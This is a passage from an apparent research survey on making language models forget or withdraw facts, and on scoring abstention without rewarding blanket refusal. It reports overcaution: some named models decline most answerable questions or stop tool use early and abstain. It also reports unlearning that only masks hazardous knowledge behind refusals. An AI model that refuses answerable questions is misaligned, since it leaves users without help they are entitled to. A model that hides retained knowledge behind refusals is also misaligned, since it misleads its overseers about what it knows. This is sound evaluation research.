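Gu and colleagues conclude that IDK+AP masks knowledge instead of removing it. On a second model, named as Llama 3 8B in most of the paper but as Qwen3 8B in one place, IDK+AP raised the refusal rate from 5.92% to 15.01%. The model still answered 70.70% of multiple-choice questions on the same hazardous topics correctly, compared with 71.09% before training and 25% for guessing.

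The training data may explain part of this result. The IDK+AP training replies include statements that the model cannot provide information on the topic or is not able to discuss it. These are policy refusals, which don't imply that the model lacks the answer, so a model that gives one while still knowing the answer is behaving as it was trained to.

This also affects the follow-up question. If a model declines because the topic is forbidden and the user asks, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer?", the truthful reply is "No", which Gu and colleagues would count as abandoning the refusal. Their "I don't know" training after RMU seems to have used the same kind of reply. If so, a real admission of ignorance might hold up better than the fall from 63.41% to 26.17% suggests.

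The scoring could also overstate consistency. "Yes" counts as standing by the refusal, so a model that tends to agree with users gets a high score. According to the paper's description, the phrase matcher also treats a bare "No." as a refusal, so it may have counted some models as consistent when they had just changed their answer. A better follow-up would repeat the original question in different words.

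A system could perhaps ignore the wording of the model's answer and instead say "I don't know" when the model's confidence is low. *Calibration vs Decision Making* (2026) found that calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, stayed low after unlearning even though accuracy on the forgotten data fell. But Gu and colleagues found that models unlearned by gradient ascent were extremely confident about the first token of their multiple-choice answers, so relying on confidence would not work with every method.

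### Training the state behind a refusal

ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, doesn't train on sample refusals. It tries to put the model into the internal state it is in when it admits ignorance:

1. The developer first applies RMU or a similar method.
2. The developer asks the resulting model 20 questions it cannot answer, such as how many neurons are in a particular John Smith's brain, with strict instructions to admit uncertainty. Averaging the activations just before each reply gives a refusal vector r for each layer.
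3. The developer trains the model so that the forgotten text produces activations close to r.

The loss for the last step is the RMU loss with the random direction replaced:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_\theta(t;x) - c\,r \right\|^2\right]$$

A separate term keeps the activations for ordinary Wikipedia text stable. The method worked best at layer 18 of Zephyr's 32. It took about six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

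With ReVa, the model initially refused slightly fewer questions than with "I don't know" training, but it maintained about 75% of its refusals after the follow-up, compared with 41%. When Gu and colleagues built ReVa on BLUR, the model maintained 98%. After RMU and ReVa, Zephyr answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, one more than the original model.

Over five rounds of paraphrased follow-ups, the share of questions that the model refused fell from 63.98% in the first round to 25.49% in the fifth. When a multiple-choice question included "I don't know" as an option, the model picked it less than 10% of the time, so refusal did not carry over well to that format. All the published ReVa results come from Zephyr and one set of hazardous topics.

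ReVa also failed when Gu and colleagues used it without RMU. The model refused only 2.43% of questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at about 65%. They conclude that the developer has to scramble the knowledge first. That would be a problem for edits to "unknown", which should leave most of the surrounding knowledge intact. But accuracy did not change, so the training may have been too weak to affect the model.

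LUNAR, an earlier method of the same type, gives a reason to doubt that scrambling is always necessary. Shen and colleagues compute the difference between two average activations at a chosen layer:

$$r_{\text{UV}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{x \in D_F} a(x)$$

D<sub>F</sub> is the forget set, and D<sub>ref</sub> is a set of questions that the model already declines to answer. The method then trains one weight matrix so that each forgotten question produces its original activation plus r<sub>UV</sub>, while retained questions keep their original activations.

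The choice of reference questions affects what kind of refusal the model gives. Shen and colleagues tried harmful requests, which trigger policy refusals, and 200 questions about invented countries, creatures and laws, which trigger admissions of ignorance. To reduce confusion between the two kinds of refusal, they chose the layer where the replies were most like a statement about lacking information and least like an objection to harm. For a changed fact such as who captains a football team, the questions about invented things are clearly the better reference.

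They used this version to remove individual facts that three models had learned in pre-training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Overlap with the removed answers fell to zero in every model. Overlap on retained questions was 0.99 for Llama2-7B, 0.98 for Qwen2-7B and 0.86 for Gemma-7B. This test is closer to withdrawing one real fact than anything in Gu and colleagues' study, and it needed no prior scrambling.

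The evidence that these models abstained is weaker. Shen and colleagues measured how closely the replies resembled stock refusals, and the models scored between 0.63 and 0.71 in this test. In the contracts test, retrained models scored about 0.36. The gap is encouraging, but a similarity score doesn't show how often the models admitted ignorance. The retained questions covered general knowledge, so the results can't show whether a model that had unlearned who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* could still say when the play was written. Shen and colleagues' robustness tests included rephrased questions, which recovered almost none of the unlearned information, but didn't include asking the model "are you sure?"

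### Forgetting without making things up

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, aim directly at forgetting without invented answers. Their method, attention shifting, changes which words the model draws on as it processes text. In a sentence about an author's father who was a hairdresser, for example, "father" and "hairdresser" normally receive a lot of attention. The method reduces the attention to such fact-bearing words and redistributes it:

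$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

Here a<sub>ij</sub> is the attention from position i to word j, m<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a fact-bearing word and 0 for any other, and λ sets how strongly attention to fact-bearing words is reduced. With λ at 0.99, attention shares of 60% for "hairdresser", 30% for "father" and 10% for "the" become about 6%, 3% and 92%. Tan and colleagues train small adapters to produce this pattern on the forget set and to slightly increase attention to important words in retained text.

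Tan and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, where GPT-4 judged whether each reply repeated the forgotten content or added plausible false information. In the main test, GPT-4 found neither problem in any reply. Accuracy rose by six percentage points on questions about neighbouring authors and fell by three points on general knowledge. When the researchers rephrased or distorted the questions, 5% to 7% of replies contained invented information.

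A model can avoid inventing an answer without admitting ignorance. Garbled text, for example, passes GPT-4's test because it makes no plausible false claim. Asked where an author born in Brussels came from, the model answered "Nobody knows." Its other replies included "blank." and "nobody." A competing method produced a worse answer, that the author was born in London. But "Nobody knows" would be false if the question were who captains Inter Miami, because the club and its players know.

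At λ = 0.8, the model still invented information in 48% of cases, and this fell to zero only at 0.99. Moderate suppression apparently left the model enough information to produce a fluent guess. Tan and colleagues say that the method may be less suitable for updating facts.

One of their examples is more promising. The model could no longer give an invented author's date of birth, but it still answered a question about the literary festivals he attended. An edit to "unknown" must likewise change the answer about one fact while preserving answers about others on the same subject, but a single example is little evidence that the method does this reliably.

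### Knowledge lost by accident

A model can also lose knowledge that nobody meant to remove. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses with two sets of harmless questions. They generated the first set from keywords in the forgotten text. For the second, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept the questions that got the worst answers.

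A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or nonsensical reply. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 1 after unlearning. Before unlearning, the figure was never above 1%. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant replies.

| Method | Questions from keywords | Questions found by search |
|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 |
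| Gradient ascent | 75.2 | 89.4 |
| NPO | 31.7 | 82.3 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 |

The 98.7% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because it represents 74 of 75 questions, all from a search designed to find failures. The keyword questions give a better idea of the damage near a forgotten topic, which was still severe. RMU caused almost no change on standard benchmarks, with the MMLU score falling only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

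Some failures had no obvious connection to the removed material. One model, asked for the best way to lose weight, replied, "Ah, the smell of freedom is so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba". A user would notice that something had gone wrong with this answer, but the invented contract dates are more dangerous because they look normal.

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the questions it had failed. This restored many of the answers, but harmful replies returned in 10% or 90% of cases, depending on the training loss. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again. After one round, only 8.1% of the keyword questions scored 1, but after a second round 65.2% did, and the researchers kept finding more failures in new searches. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary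 evidence of similar losses in models that handle both images and text.

### What carries over to facts that have ended?

None of these studies tests a fact that changed, but they confirm that suppressing the old answer is not enough to make a model answer "unknown". LUNAR offers another way to train the reply that should replace the old answer.

Gu and colleagues' objection to hidden knowledge mostly doesn't apply to this kind of edit, because the edited model should still be able to name Messi when asked about the past. If it picks him in a multiple-choice question about last season's captain, a tester should count that as a success.

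For the same reason, RMU is a poor first step for this kind of edit. Text about Inter Miami's captaincy is also about Messi, his teammates and the club, so scrambling the model's representation of that text could damage what the model knows about all of them. A method that targets particular questions is more likely to change only what the model says about the captaincy.

Asking again is a good test to borrow, but the right behaviour after an edit to "unknown" differs from the right behaviour after unlearning. A model that has forgotten hazardous knowledge should keep declining however the user asks. If the user only asks a model edited to "unknown" whether it is sure, it should repeat that it doesn't know the captain. If the user asks whether the captain is still Messi, it should answer "no". If the user shows it a club announcement naming the new captain, it should use that name. A model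 trained to keep refusing through five rounds might fail this last test while scoring perfectly on the others.

Accidental losses are harder to predict. Ko and colleagues applied LLMU, gradient ascent and NPO to a forget set of only 50 examples, and the resulting models failed on questions about food, history and everyday life. Withdrawing one fact may therefore not do less damage than unlearning hazardous knowledge, even though the latter covers whole subjects.

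## How can abstention be measured without rewarding blanket refusal?

A model that answers "unknown" to everything gets every question about a withdrawn fact right. A test therefore also needs questions that have answers and a score that penalizes needless abstention, which several common scores do badly.

### What a model that always abstains would score

ELKEN, the benchmark built around events such as Messi's transfer, has 2,171 test questions whose answers an event changes. The right answer is "unknown" for 797 and specific for the other 1,374, so a model that always answered "unknown" would get 36.7% right. All six models that Peng and colleagues tested did better, but only because most of the questions have specific answers. If "unknown" were the right answer to more than about 69% of the questions, a model that always gave it would beat GPT-4.

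One remedy is to average the success rates on the two kinds of question, so that the score doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The table shows this average and the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two rates.

| Model | Right answer is "unknown" (%) | Right answer is specific (%) | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
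| GPT-J | 28.2 | 63.9 | 46.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4 | 63.6 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 70.8 |

The average ranks a model that answers nothing above GPT-J, which gave the right new answer almost two thirds of the time, but the harmonic mean does not.

ELKEN's published figures are slightly inconsistent. GPT-4's overall score of 73.5% is possible only if the correct answer to about 39% of the questions is "unknown", and the other models' scores imply nearly the same share. That share would raise the overall score of a model that always answers "unknown" to about 39% but leave its average at 50%.

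Peng and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts an event as a success only if the model answers every in-scope question about it correctly. GPT-4 succeeded on 39.0% of events. A model that always abstained would fail every player-transfer event, because one of the questions asks for the player's new club.

### Precision, recall and the effect of the event

Researchers often measure abstention with precision and recall. Recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were called for. The F1 score is their harmonic mean. On ELKEN's counts, a model that always abstains would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 36.7% and an F1 of 53.7%. If half of the questions called for abstention, its F1 would be 66.7%.

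A model that always abstains can get a higher F1 than current models on at least one recent benchmark. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote two multiple-choice versions of each of 194 questions from research on the Arctic. One version offers the right answer, three wrong answers and the option to abstain. The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so the model should abstain. Of the eight models they tested, ChatGPT Astra had the best F1, at 0.618, and the best overall accuracy, at 0.541. By the same formulas, a model that always abstained would have an F1 of 0.667 and an accuracy of 0.5.

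Wilcox and colleagues therefore also compare how often each model abstains on the two versions:

$$\Delta = P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{right answer removed}) - P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{right answer present})$$

One measure is how much more often a model abstains when the right answer is missing than when it is present. This difference is zero for a model that always abstains or abstains at random at a fixed rate. It averaged 5.05 percentage points across the eight models, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the right answer was present. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did, the three Claude models did 36% to 49% of the time, and Astra did 63.0% of the time. Astra's rate rose to 74.1% when the right answer was missing.

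The small differences may partly reflect how obscure the questions are. A model that doesn't know a finding can't notice when it is missing from the options, so abstaining would be sensible whether or not the finding is listed. For withdrawn facts, a tester can avoid this problem by using only facts that the model knew, then comparing its answers after an event that ends the fact with its answers after an event that doesn't affect it.

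*EarthRecord* (2026) shows why recall should be reported with a second number. It tested AI agents on questions about satellite images, and in 36 runs the available evidence was insufficient to answer the question. The table compares those runs with 219 runs on recognition questions, which were not designed to call for abstention.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient (of 36 runs) | Abstained on recognition questions (%) |
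|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0 |

The first four models are almost tied on recall, but two of them abstained on about 40% of the recognition questions. They usually abstained after two or three tool calls and without looking at an image, so they seem to have stopped too early. A model like this might answer "unknown" about Inter Miami's captain even without an edit. A tester therefore has to measure abstention both before and after the edit.

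### Risk and coverage

Another approach is to report both coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that always abstains has zero coverage, so it would not appear successful.

Risk (the error rate on answered questions) and coverage (the share of questions answered) can each mislead when reported alone. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about financial facts for *FinCutBench* and sorted them by the month each fact became public. When they allowed models to abstain on recent facts, GPT-6 Astra declined 96.4% of the questions and got 98.4% of the rest right. Its risk was 1.6%, but it answered 3.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four options.

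A tester who can read a model's confidence can change the share of questions it answers by withholding answers below a confidence threshold. Elbadry and colleagues found that models are often as confident in outdated answers as in correct ones, so this method works poorly for outdated facts.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. A guess can then only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt and scoring each reply by a rule like the reward that Mohamadi and colleagues used in training:

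$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer} \\ 0 & \text{“I don't know”} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) On four-option questions, random guessing would lose an average of 2 points per question, constant abstention would score 0, and GPT-6 Astra would average about 0.03, based on its results on recent financial facts. This ranking is more sensible than ranking by accuracy, which would put random guessing above constant abstention.

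However, the rule does not make a model abstain on a withdrawn fact. Suppose a model is 95% sure that Messi captains Inter Miami. Its expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, so the rule favors answering, and the model loses 3 points because the fact has been withdrawn. Raising t to 0.96 would make it abstain, but also on every other fact of which it is 95% sure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes a similar limit in training, where each fixed penalty corresponds to a single threshold, and so to a single balance between accuracy and coverage.

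"Unknown" earns nothing even when it is the right answer, because giving it a point would bring back the original problem, as ELKEN's figures show. GPT-4 got about 290 withdrawn facts wrong, and would lose 870 points if it named somebody or something each time. It would earn about 1,098 points for its correct specific answers. It also failed on about 276 questions with specific answers, but the published results don't show how many of those failures were abstentions.

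| Scoring at t = 0.75 | Always "unknown" | GPT-4, if those 276 were all abstentions | GPT-4, if those 276 were all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" always earns 0 | 0 | About 230 | About −600 |
| "Unknown" earns 1 when it is right | 797 | About 735 | About −95 |

If each correct "unknown" earns a point, a model that always abstains would beat GPT-4, even under the assumption most favourable to GPT-4. If "unknown" earns no points, the ranking depends on how many failures were abstentions. Researchers should therefore publish abstentions and wrong answers separately, whichever score they use.

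Stating the threshold in the prompt would also help distinguish a model that has learned that Messi's captaincy is over from one that has only become more reluctant to answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest that t = 0 could be expressed as an instruction to make a best guess. If a tester gives that instruction and asks who captains Inter Miami, the edited model can reasonably name a likely successor, but it should not name Messi.

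### What AbstentionBench measures

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One of their six categories covers outdated information and draws partly on FreshQA, a question set whose maintainers keep updating the answer key. They chose two versions of the key, from October and December 2024, to fall before and after the latest training cutoff among their models. If an answer had changed between the two, they counted the question as one on which a model should abstain.

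An outdated question resembles a question about a withdrawn fact, but nobody tells the model that anything has changed, so the test can only measure general caution about changeable facts. On FreshQA, models that answered more questions correctly tended to be worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the Tülu 3 models' abstention on outdated questions became less precise over successive stages of training.

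Their grader also accepts replies that would be wrong after an edit. The grader is Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to count an approximate answer as an abstention if it comes with a disclaimer about the model's training cutoff. "Lionel Messi, as of my last update" would pass. That is a good reply from an unedited model, but a stale one from a model edited to reflect his transfer. By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B itself abstained on 95% of the outdated questions that called for abstention, and on 74% in a smaller sample. Neither figure measures how often it would stop giving the old answer after an edit.

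Across all the datasets, training a model to reason at length made abstention worse. The table gives averages for two such models and the models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B, built from it | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 0.81 | 0.46 |

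The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite final answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 image-instruction pairs for robots. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort again reduced abstention, and model size made little difference. But the newer Astra models abstain very often in the Arctic, satellite and financial tests, so a tester can't assume that a current model tends to answer too often.

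This also affects the choice of score. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because most of their models had a precision close to 1 on most datasets. An edit to "unknown" deliberately adds abstention, so needless abstention is one of its main risks, and a test of the edit must measure precision too.

### Facts that the edit should leave alone

Locality falls when abstention spreads from the edited fact to others. But a model that abstained on everything before the edit would have perfect locality, since its answers would not change. An edit that does nothing also scores well. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned TULU 2 on their events, its locality was 90.6%, but it answered only 4.7% of the in-scope questions correctly.

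A better version would use only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. It would report wrong answers and abstentions after the edit as separate failure rates, because only the abstention rate shows whether "unknown" has spread to these questions.

The choice of questions matters as much as the formula. ELKEN's out-of-scope questions all concern the people and organisations in the event, so they would detect a model that answered "unknown" to everything about Inter Miami. They could easily miss a model that answered "unknown" about captains in general, because none of them concerns a club outside the event. This failure is a particular risk after a batch of edits about departed captains.

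### Does the model choose "I don't know" for its meaning?

A model can correctly choose "I don't know" for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Gu and colleagues gave unlearned models multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, with "I don't know" as the fifth option. They then repeated the test but replaced that option with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California". A model that chooses "I don't know" because of its meaning should seldom choose the irrelevant sentence.

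The NPO-trained version of the second model studied chose the fifth option 71.01% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 71.12% of the time when it was an irrelevant sentence. The original model chose them 12.14% and 2.36% of the time, respectively. The NPO-trained version was apparently avoiding the first four options, whatever the fifth one said.

Gu and colleagues also ran a version in which the special option could appear in any of the five positions, so that random choice would pick it 20% of the time.

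| Method | Chose "I don't know" (%) | Chose the irrelevant sentence (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.87 | 3.69 | 6.18 |
| RMU | 18.32 | 15.51 | 2.81 |
| IDK+AP | 22.36 | 19.61 | 2.75 |
| Gradient difference | 19.71 | 17.88 | 1.83 |
| NPO | 19.24 | 17.65 | 1.59 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 20.77 | 19.87 | 0.90 |

NPO's rates fell close to chance. The original model chose "I don't know" least often but showed the largest difference between the two options. By this measure, none of the unlearning methods made a model more likely to choose "I don't know" because of its meaning.

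The control needs care when a tester applies it to a withdrawn fact. If the options are four players and a remark about the weather, a model that doesn't know the captain might choose the weather because it is the only option that doesn't name anybody. The tester should therefore also use the same layout for a club whose captain the model knows, where a model that understands the options will choose the captain.

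### Graders that miss an honest answer

Free-text answers avoid the problem of option positions, but a person or program must decide which replies count as abstentions. ELKEN's exact matching requires few resources and is consistent, but its scores depend on whether the model follows the required format as well as on what it knows.

The phrase matching that Gu and colleagues used allows more varied wording. In their check of 4,000 replies, it found 90.6% of the refusals, so a model that always abstained would appear to abstain about 91% of the time.

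The errors could be much larger for edits to "unknown", because different editing methods teach different wordings. "Messi has left, and the club hasn't named a successor" contains none of the phrases that Gu and colleagues list, so their method would probably miss one of the best possible replies. It also treats an opening "No." as a refusal, so it could misclassify "No. He has left the club", which is the right answer to "Is Messi the captain?"

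Language-model judges handle varied wording better, but they miss abstentions too. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three possible judges with human labels, and all three were 88% or 89% accurate. Llama 3.1 8B found 83% of the abstentions, GPT-4o 77% and Llama 3.3 70B 75%, though the other two mistook fewer other answers for abstentions than Llama 3.1 8B did. The judge's prompt also included a label saying whether the model should have abstained. The prompt warned that this label could be wrong, but it may still have influenced the judge. A tester could leave it out.

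For withdrawn facts, recording only whether the model abstained loses too much information. A grader should distinguish an admission of ignorance, the old name given as current, some other name, a policy refusal, and garbled or irrelevant text. People should then check a sample from each group, separately for each editing method, because the grader may be more accurate on one method's wording than on another's.

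### A test set for one withdrawn fact

The proposed test set below combines these designs. Nobody has run it yet. It uses Messi's invented transfer, in which the editor tells the model only that he has left Inter Miami for Inter Milan. The last three columns show how three bad outcomes would fare: a model that always answers "unknown", an edit that has no effect, and a model that answers "unknown" to every question about a captain.

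| Question | Right answer | Always "unknown" | No effect | "Unknown" for all captains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who captains Inter Miami? | Unknown | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Who leads Inter Miami out as captain these days? | Unknown | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Is Messi Inter Miami's captain? | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Is B, one of his former teammates, the captain? | Unknown | Pass | Fail | Pass |
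| Who was captain just before Messi left? | Messi | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| What is Inter Miami's stadium called? | As before the edit | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Who captains another club, which the edit doesn't mention? | As before the edit | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| After a second edit that names B as captain: who captains Inter Miami? | B | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| With a different first edit, in which Messi only changes his sponsor: who captains Inter Miami? | Messi | Fail | Pass | Fail |

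None of the three would pass more than four of the nine questions. The two yes-or-no questions are paired so that a model that had only learned to answer "no" would get the one about Messi right and the one about B wrong. The question about the stadium follows Peng and colleagues, and the one about another club fills the gap in their design. The sponsorship question adapts the paired comparison of Wilcox and colleagues to check that the model abstains because the captaincy has ended, not because the prompt or the edit mentions Messi.

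The second edit lets a tester check that the model stops answering "unknown" once it is given the missing information. The tester should then repeat the questions about Messi, since he is still a former captain and not the current one.

A tester would need many withdrawn facts and should report each row separately. The main result could be the share of facts for which a model passes all nine questions, since an average could stay high despite a failure if the other rows were easy. If a model passed on 90 of 100 facts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%. Before counting a fact, the tester should confirm that the unedited model knew the old answer, the stadium and the other club's captain. The tester should also publish how many facts failed that check.

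Real events would be better than invented ones, which a model may treat as false. The fact must then have stopped being true after the model's knowledge ends, and companies' stated cutoff dates are an uneven guide to when that is. Li and colleagues estimate the date from behaviour by plotting a model's accuracy month by month and fitting a line that stays level, falls and then levels off again. Their questions are about finance, so the date may be somewhat different for football. A tester could leave a margin of several months after the estimated date, then ask each question without the edit to check that the model still gives the old answer.
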